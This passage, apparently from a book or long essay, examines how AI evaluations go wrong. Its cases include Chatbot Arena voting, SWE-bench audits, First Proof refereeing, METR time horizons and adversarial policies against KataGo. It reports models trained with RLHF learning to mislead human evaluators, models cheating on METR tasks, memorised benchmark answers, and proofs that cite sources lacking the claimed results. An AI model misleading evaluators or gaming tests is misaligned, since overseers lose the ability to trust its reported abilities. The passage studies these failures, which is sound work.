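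Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. These people are not a random sample of the public, and nobody selects them for expertise. Some are well qualified to judge the answers because they ask about their own work. Others ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice if it is wrong.

### Errors that voters miss

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a random sample of the same comparisons. These experts did not know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one sample and 90% in another. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between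 voter-expert and expert-expert agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

The errors did not change which model won. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of comparisons, and the two experts did so in 89% and 87%. These percentages correspond to a lead of about 250 rating points among voters and 330 to 370 among the experts. Random mistakes in voting shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. The order can change if the mistakes favour one model, for example because its errors are harder to see.

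In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open language models on ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The imitators did much worse on targeted tests. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 20% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, before the training and 15% after it. ChatGPT scored 31%. The training did not improve results on tests of general knowledge or coding either.

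Imitation training did teach the models ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when prompted again, 83%. In one example, an imitator explained how one type of learning algorithm improves on another. It gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

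The crowd workers were partly right. The imitators stayed on task, which the original models often failed to do, and this is a real improvement. Crowd workers also gave higher ratings to imitators built on larger models, which did better on the targeted tests too. But Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the ratings did not cover coding, one of the subjects in which the imitators had not improved.

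Models can also be tuned to targeted tests. When the researchers instead trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. That score would be a poor guide to the model's other abilities.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) tested judges with deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy made language models significantly better judges, but it did not significantly help crowd workers. Perhaps the crowd workers had not noticed the errors, so a separate question about accuracy could not help them.

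### Length and formatting

Voters on the Arena also respond to how an answer looks. In the post *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. The ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for answer length and Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists.

Style control of this kind adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

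P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)).

Each x measures how far A's answer exceeds B's in one feature, such as length, and each γ measures how strongly that feature sways voters. The program estimates the γs and the strengths together, which is possible because a model's answers vary in length and formatting from vote to vote.

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A writes longer answers, which adds 0.25 to the total in brackets. A will win 56% of the votes, and the ordinary leaderboard will put it about 43 points ahead. With style control, the program attributes this lead to length and ranks the models level.

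The site later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so a positive tone may just tend to accompany better answers. Length raises the same problem, because a longer answer may contain a useful step that the shorter one leaves out, and style control can then rank the model too low. Researchers could avoid this by rewriting the same content at different lengths and showing voters one version at random.

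Perfect style control would remove the advantage of a longer or better-formatted answer, but it would not make voters notice a false statement. If both answers look alike and only one is true, the result still depends on what the voter knows.

### A Llama tuned for voters

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were confused because they did not find it better than models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", not the one it had released.

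In a response quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was a customised model, and that Meta's reading of the site's policy did not match what LMArena expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the released version to the site. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast, also quoted by Willison, that the released version was not tuned for the Arena and was therefore "further down" the ranking.

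Voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, so its high rating was real. But the rating was misleading for anyone who planned to use the released model. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 a similar advantage in Turing tests by having it adopt a persona, but they also reported its results without the persona.

### The best of ten tries

Developers can also gain by testing many versions privately and publishing the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

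To see how luck alone could raise a model's score, researchers submitted the same Cohere model to LMArena twice without disclosing that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

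The intervals were roughly 20 points either side of each score, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. Suppose that a developer tests ten equally good variants with independent errors of this size. The chance that even the luckiest one scores no more than x points too high is

P(largest error ≤ x) = Φ(x/10)^10,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For x = 15, this is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The average of the largest error is also about 15 points, so a developer who publishes the best of the ten scores should expect it to be about 15 points too high, although no variant is better than the others.

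Each extra variant adds less to the expected error, which is about 6 points for the best of two, 20 for the best of 27 and 22 for the best of 50. A 15-point lead means winning only 52% of votes. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model past several close rivals.

In practice the variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one raises the rating through real improvement as well as luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, they found much larger gains than luck alone would give, although they put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on how different the researchers had assumed the variants would be.

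Developers can also train their models on the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. Singh's team trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts on which a language model judges the answers. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters. Singh and colleagues reply that its scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena ratings, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training that raises a model's ArenaHard score would raise its Arena rating as much.

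### What LMArena changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, because a rating based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high.

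LMArena also argued that the error disappears as new votes arrive. If the winning variant in the earlier example receives three times as many new votes as it had during testing, the 15 points it gained by luck shrink to about four. But new votes correct only for luck, so if a developer has picked the variant that flatters voters most, new voters with the same tastes will rate it just as highly.

According to The Decoder, LMArena said it is a good thing if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This benefits people who want a pleasant chatbot, but those preferences are weak evidence that an answer about tax law is correct.

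The site has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can now put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its release only after confirming in writing that the released version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. If a model was tested anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

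Developers may still test several private variants, receive the results confidentially and withdraw a variant before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let a developer choose the instructions that a public model received on the site. This option no longer appears in the October rules.

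### Training a model to win approval

Developers use human judgements to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they approve of more likely. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how this training affects human evaluators, using a question-answering task and a programming task. After the training, evaluators approved more wrong answers, because the model had become better at persuading them when it was wrong. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewarded whatever won approval.

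Wen and colleagues then rewarded the model only when its answer matched the correct one or its program passed every automatic test. The model became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure".

Approval can therefore produce both false passes and false fails. In the imitation study, fine-tuning won the approval of literary experts whose own taste was the standard for good prose. Programs and factual answers can be checked against a standard other than the judge's taste, so researchers can measure how far approval differs from correctness. Nobody routinely makes this check on the Arena, and many of the Arena's prompts have no single correct answer.

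### Rankings on expert prompts

Gudibande and colleagues recommended domain experts and very difficult prompts, and the Arena has moved in that direction. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a separate ranking for more complex and demanding prompts, which a language model selects using criteria such as specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy. In November 2025 the site added an Expert category, which it describes as the hardest prompts from expert users.

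Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert ratings of 139 models in December 2025, with style control applied to both. The table shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1, which were almost level in the general ranking.

| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Expected share of votes for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | 49% |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | 65% |

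A company choosing by the general ranking would have had no reason to prefer Opus, though people with expert questions clearly preferred it. Older OpenAI models also scored lower on expert prompts. GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 points, depending on the version, and GPT-4.5, which had done so well in Turing tests, lost 17.

Opus's gain of 85 points was the largest of any model, so it probably includes some luck, as does the best score among many private variants. If each model's gain had a random error of 10 points, the luckiest of 139 would be expected to gain about 26 points by chance, much less than 85. The version of Opus that reasons at length before answering also gained 52 points. Across all models, those that reason before answering had a median gain of 15 points, while the others had a median loss of 9.

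These figures do not show that expert voters are better at spotting errors. The people who write expert prompts also vote on the answers, so both the questions and the judges change. Opus may be better at hard tasks in a way that any careful voter would see. Researchers could test this by showing specialists and ordinary voters the same answers to expert prompts.

### How good the winner is

A rating is also relative, so the top model may still give unsatisfactory answers. Voters can mark both answers as bad, which gives some indication of how often this happens. In contests between the 25 strongest models, Gostev found that voters rejected both answers 17% to 20% of the time before models that reason at length appeared, and about 9% of the time in the latest period he examined in 2026.

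In the second quarter of 2024, people rejected both answers to software prompts in the Expert category 23.5% of the time. In the first quarter of 2026, they still rejected both 13% of the time, even when the answers came from leading models. Gostev found less improvement in medicine, finance and law.

The decline may understate the progress, because voters' standards can rise too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

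New voters explain only part of the change. People who voted for at least a month became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who had arrived in 2023. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. They suggest that people had grown used to better models and expected more.

Researchers therefore need a fixed reference to compare how often voters reject both answers in different years. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose having voters keep judging some unchanged models, so that researchers can measure the shift in voters' standards and subtract it. Votes on which answer was better were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of these votes showed no trend, even as voters rejected both answers more often.

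## Code, proofs and research papers checked by specialists

Programs and proofs are easier to check than most answers on the Arena, because an evaluator can run code to see whether it works, and a proof is either valid or invalid. Some of this checking is automatic, which makes it practical for thousands of attempts. But specialists who examine the same work often disagree with the automatic result, finding that bad work passed or good work failed.

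### How SWE-bench marks a fix

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether an AI system can repair real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. The system receives an issue, such as a user's report of a bug, along with the project's code as it stood before anyone dealt with the issue. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, two groups of tests decide whether the patch is correct:

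- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else.

In SWE-bench, the system never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them. Many tests and problem descriptions were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one. The 500 problems kept after this review became SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to measure progress in coding.

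These tests can catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its official code, also care whether a patch is readable and follows the project's conventions.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

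METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without saying which these were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Across all the problems, including those where the AI failed the tests, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points, so a study with no human patches would have made the AI look considerably worse.

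The adjustment is only approximate. Let s be the share of a model's patches that deserve acceptance, h the share of deserving patches that maintainers accept, and f the share of undeserving patches that they accept by mistake. Then

acceptance rate = s · h + (1 − s) · f.

Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 gives the share of patches that deserve acceptance if maintainers accept 68% of deserving patches and no undeserving ones. If they also accept 10% of undeserving patches, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the patches deserve acceptance, instead of 50%. The 68% comes from 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing 34% by those limits gives an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

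Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's standards. The first two faults make a patch a false pass even if the test is meant to show only that the software works, while poor code quality does so only if the test is meant to show that maintainers would accept the patch. The mix of faults changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's patches fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

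METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The study shows that SWE-bench scores greatly overstated the share of issues that models released up to September 2025 could resolve without help. It doesn't show whether this is still true of newer models.

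### Tests that reject correct patches

Automatic marking can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. Models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for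 the other two.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, are faulty. If they were all impossible and the rest were fair, a system that did exactly what the descriptions asked could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models passed unfair tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of original patches from memory. A model that had memorised the patch would pass such unfair tests, which a skilled programmer new to the project would probably fail.

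METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is consistent with the audit, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model kept failing, and because an unfair test can still reject a patch that is wrong. But 27 issues are too few to show that tests rarely reject valid patches. If such rejections are common, METR's comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI.

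OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

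Some of these faults could raise a model's score. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass, compared with the agents' figure of 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must owe at least 10 percentage points of its score to broken ones, or about one pass in eight. OpenAI competes on this benchmark with its own models, but its method was more likely to miss faults than to report false ones, because nobody looked closely at the tasks the filter had cleared.

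### From final answers to full proofs

Many mathematics tests check only the final answer, so, like an incomplete set of software tests, they can pass faulty work. A model can reach the right number by spotting a pattern or by an invalid argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked full solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition that requires detailed proofs, by 11 leading models, including ones that had done well on final-answer tests. They found substantial weaknesses in the models' ability to write rigorous proofs.

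That result was soon out of date. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* mentions that in July 2025 one of the company's models scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. But the comparison still shows that marks for final answers can be a poor guide to the quality of the argument behind them.

Research proofs are harder to mark than olympiad proofs because there is no established solution to compare them with, and several different arguments may be right. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but had not released the solutions, so no model could have read them. They gave everyone about a week to try the questions, with no formal grading.

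The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two proofs held up under expert review. OpenAI tried a model that was still in training and thought at least six of its proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI acknowledged that for some questions a person had picked the best of several attempts. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done.

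### What referees found in the proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Four systems each received ten new problems and had one attempt, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. Two or three referees graded each of the 39 solutions as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or not worth saving.

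Referees who were unsure about a mathematical error were to class the revision as minor if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix the error without anyone needing to check the fix. The top two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven problems basically right.

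Referees repeatedly found that solutions gave meticulous detail for routine steps and too little for the hardest ones. A solution might justify a key claim by "standard arguments" that it never gave, or by citing a paper that did not contain the claim. One solution to a probability problem relied on a false lemma, for which referees constructed a counterexample. The solution presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but it does not seem to appear in the cited sources. A layperson would have had little chance of noticing such faults, particularly since persuasive wrong answers mislead non-experts even on much easier material.

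Some of the mathematics also impressed the referees. One system solved a problem about random processes in a new way, and another proved an apparently new family of cases that the human solution had not treated separately. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work.

A proof could pass even if a journal might have rejected it. The organisers had told referees to give at least "minor revisions" to any correct and comprehensible solution, however badly it was written or referenced. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One followed parts of the paper line by line, down to the labels on its diagrams, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission immediately. The pass supports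 the claim that an AI can find a correct proof, but it is a false pass for the claim that an AI can do a mathematician's work without supervision, because that work includes giving credit.

### Nine problems out of ten

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October. About 30 referees again graded anonymous solutions to ten unpublished problems, this time scoring correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. The table gives the number of correct solutions, as listed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

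| System | Main models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, used directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model both solved two more than their predecessors had in June. But the June problems were different, and with only ten problems in this round, the 95% confidence interval for ProofCouncil's success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. The results are still strong evidence that language models can write research-level proofs. They also show that performance depends heavily on the software around the model, since MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone.

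The scores would be lower under a stricter standard. Referees thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at most four were both correct and properly referenced. The figure for ProofCouncil was seven. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions also had negative average scores for exposition.

This round introduced negative marks, on a scale from −1 to 1, to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. In a simplified version, a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. A system whose proof has a probability p of being correct then expects

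p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

points, so it should submit only if p is above one half. Siege declined to answer five of the problems. This might have made its remaining answers more trustworthy, but only three of the five were correct, against seven of ten for GPT-6 Astra. With so few problems, this doesn't show that Siege is bad at judging its own proofs.

*Continual Graph Memory* also tested its own system on the ten problems, but used a language model to compare the system's results with the published answers. The paper describes these grades as comparisons of statements rather than reviews of proofs. A system could score well by reaching the right conclusion through a false argument, so its score can't be compared with the referees' figures.

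### Research papers returned to the people who asked the question

Proving a given statement is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions about AI and asked them to produce papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the two resulting papers and rejected both.

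Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents satisfied the original authors half the time, they would still fail both cases in one study out of four. At a success rate of 75%, they would fail both about 6% of the time, and at 95%, in only one study in 400. The two failures are therefore strong evidence that these agents did not do such research reliably, but weak evidence about whether they could sometimes do it. Repeating one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the failures were due to the first model but does not add a third independent question.

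Case studies can still show where an attempt fails. When agents handle the engineering but produce a paper that judges reject, a test of coding alone would miss the failure.

The original authors are unusually well placed to judge, because they know which experiments the question needs and which tempting results are mistakes. But they may also expect a good answer to resemble their own. To check for this, a study could ask other specialists to review the agents' papers alongside human papers of similar length, without saying which were which. First Proof provides slight evidence that authors don't always reject a machine's answer. One referee of a solution to the Möbius problem, evidently Schwartz himself, was shocked that it did not cite his paper, but the solution passed.

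### The scoring rule is part of the test

METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. What counts as a success is a separate decision, and it can change h enormously. In its study of maintainers, METR calculated horizons from the same patches under both standards.

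| Model | Horizon if passing the tests counts | Horizon if maintainers must accept the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length. Even so, GPT-5 ranks second under one rule and joint last under the other, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models.

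Cheating raises the same difficulty. In June 2026 METR published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose, as an invented example, that b is 0.4 and a model honestly completes 47% of tasks that take a person 16 hours. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then about 12 hours. If it passes another 28% of the tasks by cheating and the evaluator counts these as successes, its pass rate rises to 75% and its horizon to about 250 hours, well beyond the length of any task in the test. A moderate change in the pass rate moves the horizon this far because success falls slowly with task length on this curve.

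The right way to score a cheated attempt depends on the claim. A customer who wants the task done properly should count it as a failure. For someone who wants to know whether the model could have done the task honestly, leaving the attempt out may be fairer, because the model might have succeeded had it tried. Counting it as a success makes sense only if any route to a passing score is acceptable. Readers can't tell from a single published number which rule was used, and the choice can change the estimate of what the same model can handle from a long day's work to more than six weeks of it.

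### How far to trust the specialists

Specialists provide the standard in all these comparisons, but they don't always agree. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Changes in the projects' standards may explain some of this, and the maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The disagreement was largely about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these patches at least 80% of the way to acceptance. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, however, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree if they judged the same patch at the same time.

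First Proof had at least two referees per solution and an editorial board to settle differences. On one solution in June, one referee asked for minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to follow, and another called it essentially flawless, though a summary in the middle was misleading at best. Both grades count as a pass, so this disagreement did not affect the score, but a disagreement between minor and major revisions would have.

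Blinding reduces some kinds of bias, but it rarely works perfectly. METR did not tell maintainers who had written a patch, but acknowledges that they might have recognised an AI's style or a patch their own project had already accepted. First Proof gave the systems animal names so that referees could not favour a particular company, but the referees still knew that every solution came from a machine. A referee who expects machine proofs to sound more convincing than they are may look harder for gaps than she would in a colleague's proof. This effect can't be measured because the referees were given no human proofs to assess alongside the machine ones. A single referee had checked the human solutions separately, and their authors could then revise them.

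Specialists can also be wrong about the answer itself. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) describes 50 unpublished problems that the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected from researchers in theoretical physics. They first marked nearly 90% of GPT-6 Astra's answers correct. To find out where it had gone wrong, they showed it the human solutions, and it pointed out subtle mistakes in them. After checking, the physicists raised its score to 49 out of 50.

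The correction was fair to the model, but reviewing only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score. If a physicist and the model had made the same mistake on another problem, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them. Checking a random sample of the answers marked right would show whether this had happened.

The greatest practical limit is the specialists' time. In October, First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to grade at most 45 solutions, or at least 1.3 days of specialist work for each. GPT-6 Astra had produced its ten solutions for $36 in total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released proofs for 372 open problems earlier that month. At the referees' rate, grading them all would take about 500 days of specialist work, which would fall to the few people who know each field.

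For 42% of these problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This removes the risk that a referee overlooks a gap. But somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. Nobody had confirmed this when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

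## Opponents and questions chosen to make a system fail

An opponent can steer a system towards whatever it does worst, whereas a specialist who reviews a finished proof can find only the faults already in it. A test designer can get an effect similar to an opponent's by keeping only the questions that systems answer wrongly. In the board game Go, for example, a program too weak to beat a novice learned to beat one that is stronger than any human champion.

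### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that the computer scientist David Wu first published in 2019, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search program explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" per move measures how far it searches.

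Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's reply. Because it started with no knowledge of Go, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and gradually made its opponent stronger.

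The program first won by exploiting a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and people normally remove hopeless stones before counting territory. Under the computer rules in use, territory that still contained enemy stones did not count. The program left hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of these games. As evidence about Go as people play it, this result is close to a false fail, although KataGo had trained under the same rules.

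The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training. This time the program found a weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a loop around some of the program's stones, then captures the whole loop. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

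The adversarial program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the program still won 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 83%). A search that deep takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so longer searches are not a practical defence.

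The program is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a collection of match records from the same team, reports that one of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice by comfortable margins. A single rating for each player, like those on Chatbot Arena, can't represent these results. Suppose KataGo beats the novice 99% of the time and the novice beats the program 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds (99 × 9 = 891) and predicts that KataGo will beat the program 99.9% of the time, but KataGo nearly always loses to it.

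A person can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the program's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a customised version of KataGo. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top human player would beat virtually anyone.

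Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. These users were skilled, but they were mostly trying to play well, which rarely leads to such loops. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that the positions seldom occur in human games but that a simple strategy reliably creates them. If a loop decided one ordinary game in 1,000, a player would have about a 10% chance of seeing that happen in 100 games. The trained program had very little knowledge of Go, but its training rewarded anything that made KataGo lose.

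### Defences that worked until the next attack

In December 2022 KataGo's training began to include practice games that started from positions with loops. These were 0.08% of the games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attack had almost stopped working. It won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against that version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move.

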